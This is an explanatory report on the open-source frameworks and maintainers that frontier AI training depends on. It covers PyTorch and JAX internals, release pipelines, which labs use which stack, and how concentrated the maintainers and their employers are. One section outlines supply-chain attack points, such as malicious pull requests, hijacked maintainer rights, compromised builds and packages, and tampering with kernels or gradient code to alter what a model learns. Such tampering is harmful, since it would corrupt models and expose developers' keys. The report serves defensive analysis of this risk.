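# Frontier AI training's reliance on a few open-source frameworks and their maintainers

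## What software does a large training run depend on?

A large language model consists of numbers called weights, and training sets them. A developer feeds text to the model in batches, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. A large run repeats this many thousands of times on thousands of chips.

Few developers write the software for a large training run from scratch. They build on a training stack, the layers of software between their own model code and the chips. Much of the stack is open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. The top layer is a framework, the library in which developers write the model. The two main frameworks are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and JAX, which began at Google. PyTorch runs mostly on GPUs, the graphics processors that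 Nvidia and AMD sell. JAX runs on both GPUs and TPUs, the chips that Google designs for machine learning. The lower layers vary with the chip. These are the usual ones for two common pairings of framework and chip.

| Layer | What it does | PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs | JAX on Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Holds the model code and computes gradients | PyTorch | JAX |
| Distribution library | Splits one model over many chips | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, PyTorch's FSDP | XLA, following the developer's annotations |
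| Compiler | Turns framework code into kernels | TorchInductor | XLA |
| Kernels | Each runs one numerical operation on the chip | Triton, cuBLAS, cuDNN | XLA's own, and Pallas |
| Collective communication | Combines data across chips | NCCL | XLA |

### One training step

A step begins when a batch of text, already converted to numbers, reaches the model code. That code is ordinary Python, and it describes the model as a long sequence of operations on arrays, most of the work being matrix multiplication. Running the sequence from start to end is the forward pass. It yields a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions were bad. The framework then goes back through the same operations with the chain rule of calculus and works out how the loss would change with each weight. This is the backward pass, and its result is the gradient, *g*. In the simplest case the update is

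$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks.

Developers usually write only the forward pass, and the framework derives the backward pass from it. JAX, for instance, can differentiate Python code that contains loops, conditionals and recursion. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so about two thirds of the arithmetic in a training step comes from code that nobody on the model team wrote and few of them have much reason to read.

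Python is far too slow to do the arithmetic itself, so a compiler translates the operations into kernels, small programs that each run one numerical operation on the chip. This step is optional in PyTorch, and PyTorch's documentation page *torch.compiler* (2023) describes its three components. TorchDynamo hooks into the Python interpreter and records the model's operations as a graph. AOT Autograd adds the backward pass to that graph ahead of time. TorchInductor then generates fast code from the graph, mainly through Triton on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs. Triton is OpenAI's language and compiler for writing GPU kernels in a style close to Python. JAX sends its operations through Google's XLA compiler by default. MaxText's guide *JAX, XLA, and Pallas* attributes the simplicity of MaxText, an open JAX codebase for language models, to how much work the compiler does. Developers who want to write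 a kernel by hand can use Pallas, a JAX extension.

Some kernels come from Nvidia libraries rather than a compiler. cuBLAS provides matrix routines, and cuDNN provides neural-network operations such as attention and convolution. Nvidia ships both as compiled files without the source code. PyTorch's maintainers build each release against particular versions of such components. An older copy of the project's release table pairs PyTorch 2.1 with cuDNN 8.7.0.84 on one version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and with cuDNN 8.9.2.26 on another.

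There can also be several kernels for the same operation. PyTorch 2.13 added CuTeDSL, a kernel language built on an Nvidia library, as an alternative to Triton for matrix multiplication and one kind of normalisation (PyTorch, 2026). In version 2.14, announced on 2 September, TorchInductor can time the new kernels against Triton's and PyTorch's own and select the fastest (PyTorch, 2026). The code that multiplies two matrices in a given run may therefore depend on the chip, the size of the matrices and the release, and anyone auditing that code would first have to find out which kernel the run used.

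By this point each chip, or group of chips, has a gradient for its own share of the batch. A collective communication library adds these gradients together and sends the sum to every chip. Nvidia's library is NCCL, which the company describes as a set of routines tuned for its own GPUs and networking. AMD's *RCCL Documentation* describes a counterpart with similar routines for AMD GPUs. PyTorch uses NCCL through an adapter layer, which is changing quickly. Version 2.14 added a new adapter called nccl2, and eight weeks later PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.15 with a rewritten NCCL adapter as the default.

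The last component is the optimizer, the routine that applies the update. Most large runs use a more elaborate method than the formula above, typically Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each weight's step by running averages of its past gradients. As of version 2.12, PyTorch had four optimizers, including Adam and AdamW, that can do the whole update in a single kernel (PyTorch, 2026). When a developer turns this option on, one small piece of code updates every weight the optimizer trains, at every step.

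### Splitting a model over many chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, and the gradients and the optimizer's running averages take up more. Nvidia's Megatron-LM library divides the model across chips. The original paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019), describes what engineers call tensor parallelism, which splits a single array operation across several devices so that each holds part of a matrix and computes part of the product. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues combined it with pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of the model on different chips, and data parallelism, which gives copies of the model different parts of the batch. They ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs and reached 52% of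 the chips' theoretical peak speed. The library is still growing. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training trillion-parameter models, cites an implementation of its method in Megatron's core.

DeepSpeed, which Microsoft started, handles the same memory limit differently. Plain data parallelism wastes a lot of memory because every copy of the model stores all the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. DeepSpeed divides these among the chips and fetches each piece when a layer needs it. PyTorch has its own version, called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed both work on top of PyTorch, and the unofficial study notes in AI-HPC's *NCCL Deep Dive* describe both as leaving the movement of data between GPUs to NCCL. A developer who switches from one to the other therefore still depends on PyTorch and NCCL.

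### From a contribution to an installed package

Programmers call the public project that publishes code "upstream" and anyone who uses that code "downstream". PyTorch is a fair example of how code gets from upstream to downstream, though projects differ in the details and the description below draws partly on older documents.

To change PyTorch, a contributor copies its repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. According to PyTorch's *Typical Pull Request Workflow* (2023), a team member labels the request within two working days and assigns reviewers. Continuous integration, the automated system that builds and tests each proposed change, runs a first set of tests. One approving review is enough unless someone has noted otherwise. The contributor may then start the merge by typing a command to a bot. The bot runs a longer set of tests, which take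 another six to eight hours, and merges the change if they pass. Further tests with related libraries follow the merge, and the PyTorch team may undo the change if those fail.

Version 2.14 came out about eight weeks after version 2.13 and contained 2,995 commits (recorded changes) from 487 contributors, or more than fifty commits a day.

To make a release, the maintainers (the people with the right to approve and merge changes) start from a copy of the code that has passed its tests. They build candidates, fix regressions, and then promote a candidate to stable. In an older copy of PyTorch's instructions, they promote it first to the project's own cloud storage and then to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software. The PyPI step cannot be repeated. According to an equally old PyTorch note, running the promotion scripts requires access to the project's Amazon cloud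 account, its channel on the package manager conda, and its PyPI repositories.

Users generally download a wheel, Python's prebuilt package format. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow*, a wheel needs no compilation on the user's machine because the installer, usually pip, just unpacks it. The user therefore receives machine code that was produced on someone else's computer. Compiled packages need a separate wheel for each combination of Python version, operating system and processor, and PyTorch also has separate wheels for different CUDA versions. In its notice *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*, the PyTorch project assigned the CUDA 13.0 builds to PyPI and left the builds for older CUDA versions on its own download site.

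Instead of installing a prebuilt wheel, a developer can download PyTorch's source code and compile it. PyTorch's *Notice* on the end of CUDA 12.6 wheels explains that, from version 2.15, this is the supported path for owners of some older GPUs. A large developer may compile its own copy for other reasons, such as to include private modifications. Compiling from source removes the dependence on PyTorch's build machines and published wheels, but it doesn't protect against a bad change already in the source.

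### Where hostile code could enter

An attacker could try to put harmful code into a training run at five points along this path: a contribution that reviewers accept, a maintainer's permissions, the build system, the published package, or a dependency (another package that the published one needs). This list condenses a longer one in SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. SLSA (2025) added requirements for writing, reviewing and managing source code in version 1.2; before that, its levels mostly covered builds.

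An attacker can get harmful code into a framework without a break-in by submitting a change that looks like an improvement or an innocent mistake and getting a reviewer to approve it. The working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* covers some technical tricks, such as following a harmful commit with one that cancels it, so that a reviewer of the combined change sees nothing wrong. The draft has no remedy for harmful code that simply looks benign, or for reviewers who approve changes without reading them. Under PyTorch's one-approval rule, an outside contributor may need to convince only one reviewer and pass the tests.

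A maintainer's rights are more useful to an attacker. The attacker can get them by stealing an account or by doing years of good work under a false identity, and an honest maintainer can also turn malicious. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* describes how a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a change that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught that change. But even where a rule requires review, an administrator can often switch it off, push a change and switch it back on, and two trusted people who collude can satisfy it. PyTorch merges changes through a bot, and SLSA warns that a person who controls both a personal account and a bot with merge rights can act as two people.

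Attacks on the build system compromise software without changing its source code. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA uses as its example, intruders installed software on the company's build platform that inserted malicious behaviour into each build, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed it. When successive build jobs share a machine, a malicious job can also replace a build tool that the next job then uses. SLSA addresses this by starting every build on a clean machine.

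An attacker with the right credentials can replace a published package without tampering with the build. At Codecov, a company that makes testing tools, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded directly. PyTorch's release process is similarly exposed wherever a password or key is enough to write to its storage or its PyPI project.

Each dependency also has its own contributors, maintainers, build system and packages. PyTorch 2.13, for example, requires exactly version 3.7.1 of Triton, so anything in that version comes with PyTorch. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who mapped the packages around PyTorch and TensorFlow, an older Google framework, and found that a large number of projects depend on a few critical ones. *Conjunctive Poisoning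 in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 incident in which attackers used a compromised PyTorch dependency to copy users' SSH keys, the files that let a person log in to other machines.

### Two kinds of harm

That incident is an example of the more familiar harm, hostile code running on someone's computers. When a program imports a Python package, Python executes the package's code with all the permissions the program has. A training program can read the weights and the training data, and it often holds the keys to the storage where the developer saves copies of the model. An attacker might want to steal the weights directly, but they are large (two terabytes in the example above), and a transfer of that size out of a cluster ought to be noticeable. Keys and passwords are tiny, so their theft is harder to notice, and they give access to the rest.

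The other harm is to the model itself, since a change in a kernel, in the summing of gradients or in the optimizer could alter what it learns while the run appears normal. Cutting a cluster off from the internet is a good defence against theft but does not prevent this, because the altered code needs no outbound connection. A crude attack would make the model somewhat worse, and the developer would lose money without knowing why. A more ambitious attacker would want to give the model a particular behaviour, which looks much harder to do from inside the stack. A matrix kernel handles arrays of numbers and has no information about the text they came from or the model they belong to, and the attacker would have to predict how a small numerical error would affect a run whose design is secret. An attacker who can run arbitrary code in the training program faces fewer of these obstacles, since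 that code can inspect the model and change the weights directly.

Tampering is also hard to detect by rerunning a training step and comparing the results. By default, one of PyTorch's fast attention kernels gives slightly different gradients when it processes the same input twice, because the order in which the GPU adds up numbers varies. A different result is therefore little evidence of tampering. Version 2.13 introduced an option, off by default, that makes this kernel's gradients identical to the last bit, and PyTorch's developers measured a slowdown of well under 1% on long inputs.

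The real incidents that *Conjunctive Poisoning* lists are key theft, vulnerabilities in a popular model library from the company Hugging Face, and injection attacks on automated build pipelines. None of them involved someone altering a model through the software that trained it. That could mean that nobody has managed it or that it is hard to notice, and we can't tell which from the list.

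## Which frameworks do frontier developers train on?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have each disclosed some of the software behind a recent model, and each disclosure includes PyTorch or JAX. Most are very short. Google's is a single sentence, and Anthropic's is one entry in a summary table. For other developers, the evidence is older or comes from press reports, job adverts or released code.

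Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. A technical report or a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and limits) is the developer's own statement about a particular model. The code a company releases may differ from the code it runs. A job advert shows what skills the company wants, and an executive's post may describe a plan.

### The public evidence

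The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight OpenAI models, cites the original papers for PyTorch and for Triton, OpenAI's kernel language. The card is more than a year old and does not cover GPT-5.6 or any other closed model. OpenAI probably trained its closed models of that period with PyTorch as well, because it has little reason to maintain two training stacks.

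Anthropic has described its frameworks in nearly the same words since 2024. Its *Model Card Claude 3* names PyTorch, JAX and Triton as core frameworks, used on hardware from Amazon and Google, and Anthropic named all three again for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025. On its Transparency Hub, a public collection of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) lists them for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and adds Microsoft's cloud. The list begins with "including", so there may be others. It also covers "development" as a whole, without separating the frameworks used for the long first phase of training on text from those used for the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic may use JAX partly for inference, the running of finished models. Glenn's Digital Garden, a researcher's public notes, records that Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and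 appears to use JAX to do so.

The hub has no software entry for seven other Claude models released since June 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The omission is a change in what the summaries contain, not evidence that Anthropic has changed frameworks.

Google is the clearest case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* states, "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways." The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also names JAX and lists the chips as TPUs, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card, from February 2026, refers readers to it for hardware and software. Google has since issued cards for newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one from August for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

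Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* says that Pathways coordinates a run over tens of thousands of chips. The guide also describes other packages that Google offers its cloud customers: Flax for writing models, Optax for optimizers, Orbax for saving copies of the model during a run, Grain for feeding in data and Tokamax for custom kernels. If Gemini's engineers use the same set, "JAX" on a model card covers at least half a dozen separate packages.

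xAI may be leaving the shared frameworks altogether. It trained Grok-1, its 2023 model, with JAX, according to Glenn's Digital Garden's *JAX* (2025). On 28 May 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had nearly finished the first version of a training stack written in C, a language much closer to the hardware than Python. International Business Times' *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster* reports that engineers designed it for one cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, and that Musk expects it to run more than ten times as fast as JAX. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) adds that he confirmed its use for Grok v5. Both reports rest on Musk's posts on X, so they are evidence of an intention and not of a finished run.

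The claimed tenfold speedup is hard to believe. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian news report, cites The Information's finding that xAI's Colossus cluster used about 11% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, compared with 40% at competing laboratories. Ten times 11% is 110%, which no chip can reach, and starting from 40%, better software could gain at most a factor of 2.5. Musk may have meant a narrower comparison, such as a very large run on which JAX performs badly. But Bug also cites Bloomberg's account of slow links between xAI's sites and a mix of old and new chips, and rewriting the software in C would not fix either problem.

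International Business Times raises Amdahl's law as a further obstacle. If engineers speed up a fraction *p* of a program's running time by a factor *k*, the whole program speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If moving data between chips takes a fifth of each training step and the new code does not shorten that time, *p* is 0.8. The step can then become at most five times faster, however much the code speeds up the rest.

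DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, has published far more detail than the others. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's training software down to individual kernels. The company built its own trainer, which still uses parts of PyTorch.

Meta started PyTorch and Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM, so both have strong reasons to train on their own software. Nvidia's researchers did so in the 2021 trillion-parameter experiments. Glenn's Digital Garden's *System architecture* infers from job adverts that Mistral uses Slurm, a program that allocates machines on a shared cluster, and reports that Meta uses it on its large training clusters. Slurm can start both JAX and PyTorch jobs, so its use doesn't show which framework a company trains on. Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot have released the weights of many models, but weights are arrays of numbers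 that any framework can load, so they don't show which software produced them.

In the table, a dash means that the detail lacks confirmation. The developer may still have published it somewhere.

| Developer | Framework | Chips | Communication library | Newest confirmed source | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PyTorch, with Triton | — | — | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, August 2025 | Cited in a model card |
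| Anthropic | PyTorch and JAX, with Triton | Rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | — | Anthropic, on Opus 5, July 2026 | Stated in a model summary |
| Google | JAX, with Pathways | TPUs | Probably XLA | Google DeepMind, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Stated in model cards |
| DeepSeek | Own trainer, with parts of PyTorch | Nvidia GPUs; some kernels also tested on Huawei's Ascend | — | *DeepSeek-V4*, June 2026 | Stated in a technical report |
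| xAI | JAX for Grok-1; C stack planned for Grok v5 | Nvidia GB300 for the C stack | — | Tesla North, May 2026 | Executive's claim |
| Nvidia | PyTorch, with Megatron-LM | Nvidia GPUs | NCCL | Narayanan and colleagues, 2021 | Stated in a paper, but old |
| Meta | Probably PyTorch | — | — | Its history with PyTorch | Inferred |
| Mistral | — | — | — | Job adverts that mention Slurm | Inferred, scheduler only |
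| Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot | — | — | — | Released weights | Unknown |

The communication library column has the most blanks. PyTorch normally uses NCCL on Nvidia chips, so OpenAI and Meta probably depend on NCCL or a modified copy of it, but a model card that names only the framework doesn't show which.

### What "uses PyTorch" leaves open

If an attacker gets a harmful change into PyTorch, it reaches a frontier training run only after the maintainers release it, the developer adopts that release, and a run starts or restarts on the new version. At PyTorch's present pace, the wait for a release is at most about eight weeks. The other two steps depend on the developer, so the total delay could differ by a year between two companies that both use PyTorch.

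The simplest way to slow the arrival of upstream changes is to pin versions, which means telling the installer to accept only one exact release of each package. Nothing new arrives until someone changes the pin. Nvidia goes further by running its own training stack in containers, which are sealed bundles of a program and the libraries it needs. Every machine in the run gets the same versions, including any compromised package that was present when an engineer built the bundle.

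Pinning also makes each upgrade bigger. At the rate commits went into PyTorch 2.14, a team that upgrades every six months takes in about 9,000 commits at once, far more than it could read. Pinning also leaves old flaws in place longer, because the team doesn't get a fix until it upgrades unless an engineer manually applies it to the older version.

A large developer may instead keep a fork, a private copy of the project with its own modifications. Its engineers decide when to merge upstream changes and which ones to take. If they have rewritten a function, a harmful upstream change to it may never run. But far fewer people read a private fork than the public project, and outside researchers who might have spotted a problem can't see the code.

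If a developer has written its own matrix multiplication kernel, tampering with PyTorch's version will not affect the model's arithmetic. But the training program still imports PyTorch, so custom kernels do little to stop hostile code in the package from stealing keys and passwords. An in-house trainer has a similar limit, since it can replace Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed and still run on PyTorch.

The delays help only if someone else notices the attack before the laboratory installs the release. If a malicious package steals passwords, one of PyTorch's many other users may see strange network traffic within days. But a subtle error in a gradient calculation could go unnoticed for a year, in which case waiting six months would not help.

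### How much of the stack DeepSeek replaced

*DeepSeek-V4* covers two models. DeepSeek trained the larger one, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company says it replaced standard software for speed and reproducibility, so any security benefit is a by-product.

DeepSeek's V4 design would have needed hundreds of small operations from ATen, PyTorch's built-in library of array routines. Each one reads its inputs from the chip's memory and writes its results back, so a long chain of them wastes time on memory traffic. DeepSeek's engineers replaced the vast majority with fused kernels, which do several operations in one pass. They wrote these kernels in TileLang, an open-source kernel language.

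Next, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, with DeepGEMM, its own open-source library. It wanted each token's result to be identical to the last bit wherever the token sat in a batch. cuBLAS does not provide this property, called batch invariance, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs round much more finely, but the order still matters. A common technique called split-k can change that order by dividing a long sum among several processors on the chip. DeepSeek gave up split-k in most cases and had to find other optimisations to recover the lost speed. It reports matching or beating standard split-k in most major scenarios.

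DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote much of the communication between chips. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, which sit on different chips. A conventional program sends the tokens out, computes, and then sends the results back. The engineers combined these steps in one kernel that handles the experts in small groups, computing one group while the next group's tokens arrive. When running finished models, the combined kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that kept the steps separate, and up to 1.96 times as fast on work where response time matters most. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and released the Nvidia version.

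DeepSeek's trainer also sums the experts' gradients in an unusual way. It rounds them to 16 bits, which halves the data it has to send. Rounding errors would build up if the chips added 16-bit numbers in a chain, so the chips first exchange their pieces and then each adds its share in 32-bit arithmetic. The report describes this method but doesn't name the library that carries the data.

After all this, DeepSeek still depended on other people's code in several places:

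- **PyTorch.** DeepSeek's trainer saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. It uses TorchFX, a PyTorch tool, to record the model's operations and find the smallest set that would rebuild each result. A minority of the ATen operators also remained.
- **TileLang.** DeepSeek works closely with the outside community that develops the language, but it depends on that community's compiler for most of its kernels.
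- **TVM-FFI.** The small programs that launch TileLang kernels are built on this interface from TVM, an open-source compiler project.
- **Z3.** TileLang's compiler uses this theorem prover to check facts about whole numbers, for instance whether an array index stays within bounds.
- **Nvidia's CUDA tools.** DeepSeek wrote the released version of its communication kernel in CUDA, and it matched TileLang's rounding behaviour to that of Nvidia's compiler.

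The company also took methods from published research, such as the Muon optimizer and ZeRO, the technique DeepSpeed uses to split a model's memory among chips. Such methods carry no supply-chain risk when the developer writes its own implementation.

DeepSeek replaced most of the code that does the arithmetic, but this added new dependencies. One that few people would expect in a training stack is Z3, a theorem prover. The compiler uses its results to decide where to insert barriers, which make parallel threads wait for one another. A wrong result could produce a kernel that sometimes reads a number before another thread has finished writing it. An attacker could try to damage DeepSeek's training through TileLang or Z3 as well as through PyTorch, and the two smaller projects may get less scrutiny. The trainer also uses TorchFX, so it still has to load PyTorch, which puts keys and passwords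 at risk.

Rerunning a training step is normally a poor test for tampering because the results vary even when nothing has been altered. DeepSeek removed the main causes of that variation, which makes tampering easier to detect. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each processor on the chip adds its contributions into a separate buffer, and the program then combines the buffers in a fixed order. If two runs of the same step still differ, the difference points to another cause, such as a faulty chip, a different library version or a deliberate alteration.

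This test can't detect a library that an attacker altered before the first run, because the library will give the same wrong answer on the second. DeepSeek can partly address this by comparing a TileLang kernel bit for bit with a hand-written CUDA version of the same operation, since an attacker would have to alter both in the same way to pass. But if the two versions go through Nvidia's compiler, a single change there could affect both.

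### What closed developers leave out

The one-line statements from Google and Anthropic omit version numbers, any list of private changes and the name of the communication library. They also omit how long each company waits before adopting a new release and who reviews it in the meantime. If PyTorch's maintainers found malicious code in one of last year's releases, nobody outside Anthropic could tell from its public summaries whether it had used that release to train Claude.

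Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this private. An attacker who knows the exact version of every package can search for known flaws in those versions or target the least protected dependency. General facts, such as whether a company maintains a fork of NCCL or how often it upgrades, would be of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to judge a developer's exposure.

Popularity figures such as PyPI download counts can't establish which frameworks frontier developers train on. An automated test system that reinstalls PyTorch for each proposed code change can add thousands of downloads a month without training anything. A laboratory that copies one wheel to its own servers and installs it across 100,000 GPUs adds only one download, and it may add none if it compiles a private fork from source.

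Counts of research papers have a different bias, because they mostly measure what academics use, and closed developers publish few papers about their main models. They also give a student's experiment on one GPU the same weight as a run on a large cluster. If 10,000 projects used one GPU each and a single developer's project used 100,000, that developer would account for about 0.01% of the projects and 91% of the GPUs. JAX could therefore look rare in both kinds of count and still account for a large share of frontier training, since Google trains Gemini with it.

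## How many people and employers maintain this code?

PyTorch 2.14 contained changes from 487 people. Far fewer could approve those changes, and probably fewer still could publish the finished package. The project could lose a hundred occasional contributors with little effect, but it might struggle to put out another release without the few people who run its build system.

Engineers often measure this risk by the bus factor, the fewest people whose sudden loss would stall a project. One way to estimate it is to identify each file's experts, usually the people who wrote most of it, and count how many of the most knowledgeable people must be removed, one at a time, before more than half of the files have no expert. If one programmer is the only expert on 60 of 100 files, the bus factor is 1, even if fifty others share the remaining 40.

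The bus factor covers knowledge of the code but not the power to approve changes to it. The share of merged changes approved by the busiest reviewers is a better measure of that power. If five reviewers approved 70% of last year's changes, most of the changes users installed depended on those reviewers' judgement, however many people wrote them.

Employers matter too, because colleagues can all leave a project at once. Their company may lay off the team or give it other work, and an intruder in the company's network may be able to reach several of their accounts. Employer concentration is the sum of squared shares,

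$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where *s*ᵢ is the fraction of maintainers who work for employer *i*. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1 when everyone has the same employer and 1/*n* when *n* maintainers have *n* different employers. Its inverse, 1/*H*, is the number of equally large employers that would give the same value.

### PyTorch's core maintainers

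The core maintainers have the final say on technical decisions in PyTorch. *Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki are now PyTorch Core Maintainers* gives the employers of all seven people in the group at that time. Five worked at Meta, one at Nvidia and one at Fireworks AI, so

$$H = \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 = \tfrac{27}{49} \approx 0.55$$

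which is equivalent to about 1.8 equally large employers. The announcement probably dates from between late 2023 and early 2025, since PyTorch listed five core maintainers in the documentation for version 2.1 and PyTorch listed all seven in version 2.6. For the original five, with the same employers, *H* would have been 0.68. Bialecki, who worked at Nvidia, accounts for the whole improvement. Had only Desmaison joined, *H* would have risen to 0.72, because he was at Meta.

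The next large change came when Soumith Chintala, who had led PyTorch for about eight years, left Meta in late 2025. *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (Chintala, 2025) lists designer, manager and release engineer among the jobs he had done on the project. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, records that he became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, in January 2026. Core maintainers keep their positions when they change jobs, and the notice for a December meeting, *PyTorch Core Maintainers Meeting* (2025), still lists the same seven people. His departure from Meta by itself lowers *H* for the seven from 0.55 to 0.39, although nobody's rights over the code changed.

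In January 2026, Desmaison welcomed Natalia Gimelshein, Horace He and Joe Spisak as core maintainers in *New Core Maintainers Announcement*. The group had looked for gaps in its roles at two earlier meetings. *Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports that Desmaison replaced Chintala as lead in May. The August notice, *PyTorch Core Maintainer Meeting*, lists nine people and no longer includes Dmytro Dzhulgakov, the member from Fireworks.

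That notice lists no employers, so any current figure is an estimate. Spisak has also left Meta, and SXSW London's *Joe Spisak* describes him as a vice president at Reflection AI. The estimates here assume that Bialecki is still at Nvidia and that Desmaison, Gregory Chanan, Nikita Shulga and Edward Yang are still at Meta. If Gimelshein and He also work at Meta, *H* is 39/81. If each works for a company with no other core maintainer, *H* is 21/81.

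| Core maintainers | Employers | *H* | Equivalent number of equal employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, version 2.1 | 4 Meta, 1 Fireworks | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Seven, after Desmaison and Bialecki joined | 5 Meta, 1 Nvidia, 1 Fireworks | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| The same seven, after Chintala left Meta | 4 Meta, 1 Nvidia, 1 Fireworks, 1 elsewhere | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Nine, August 2026 | 4 Meta, 1 Nvidia, 1 Thinking Machines Lab, 1 Reflection AI, 2 unconfirmed | 0.26 to 0.48 | 2.1 to 3.9 |

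Even this range depends on old labels. If one of the four had left Meta for another company, *H* could be as low as 0.19. Still, Meta's share of the group has fairly clearly fallen, from five in seven to between four and six in nine. These figures describe the people who would settle a dispute, not those who review the code each day. Meta could employ most of the daily reviewers even if its employees held fewer than half of the core positions.

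### Maintainers of single modules

Module maintainers, who each look after one or more parts of PyTorch, are responsible for most reviewing. The maintainer list that came with version 2.6 covers 34 modules. It includes 54 people who were active module maintainers, plus three core maintainers who had no module at the time. It also includes many emeritus maintainers, who used to look after a module.

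The 54 active maintainers were spread unevenly across modules. Eight modules had no active maintainer and five had exactly one. Desmaison was active on six modules and Yang on five, so adding up the modules' lists would overstate the number of people.

PyTorch has since revised the list. In June 2026, it named nine active maintainers for distributed training and five for Build + CI, the project's build and test system (PyTorch, 2026). The table compares maintainer counts for some of the modules in version 2.6 and on the page that PyTorch last updated in March 2026.

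| Module | Version 2.6 (early 2025) | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed training | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Build + CI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| TorchDynamo (records the model as a graph) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Neural-network layers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Optimizers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear algebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiprocessing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested tensors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse tensors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast Fourier transform (FFT) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

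Distributed training, the part that matters most to a frontier developer, has gained maintainers since version 2.6, and five of the six who were active then were still active in June 2026. Build + CI had the same five maintainers throughout, two of whom, Shulga and Desmaison, are also core maintainers. The project has hundreds of authors, and all of their work passes through the build and CI systems that these five people maintain.

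PyTorch's modules for sparse tensors, nested tensors and the fast Fourier transform (FFT) appear to have only emeritus maintainers. Sparse tensors are arrays that consist mostly of zeros, nested tensors hold sequences of different lengths, and the Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies. These modules may have more support than the list suggests, because a documentation page can lag behind the actual permissions in a repository and an emeritus maintainer has not necessarily left the project. Three of the six people who used to maintain nested tensors still look after other modules. PyTorch listed Ke Wen as emeritus for distributed training in March and as active again in June.

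Still, a pull request to one of these modules has no obvious reviewer. Someone from another part of the project has to review it, and may know the code less well. A numerical error in the FFT code would not affect a language model that never computes a Fourier transform. Hostile code hidden there could be more serious, because it could run whenever a program imports PyTorch, even if the model never uses the module.

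The module list is not enough to calculate a bus factor. The sparse tensor module has had no active maintainer since at least version 2.6, yet it remains in PyTorch. Chintala's departure is a slightly better test of how losing people affects the project, and PyTorch kept releasing new versions about every eight weeks in the second half of 2026. But he was already emeritus on two modules and remained a core maintainer, so the project did not lose someone doing much of its daily reviewing. Losing several Build + CI maintainers at once would be a harder test.

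### Authors, reviewers and publishers

Authors are the easiest people to count because every copy of PyTorch's repository contains the full commit history. Ecosyste.ms, a service that gathers statistics on open-source projects, counted 17,009 commits by 1,352 committers in the year to June 2026, and 105,518 commits by 6,318 committers over PyTorch's whole history. The 15 people who had opened the most pull requests accounted for about 24% of the PyTorch pull requests the service had indexed, a fairly broad spread for a project of this kind.

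These figures count PyTorch's merge bot as a committer, and its 5,334 commits are the most in the project's history. Ecosyste.ms measures how evenly developers share the work as 1 minus the top committer's share of all commits, so PyTorch's score of 0.949 is based on the bot's share. The figures also list some people more than once because they used several email addresses. Shulga has three entries totaling 2,870 commits, and Yang has two totaling 3,277.

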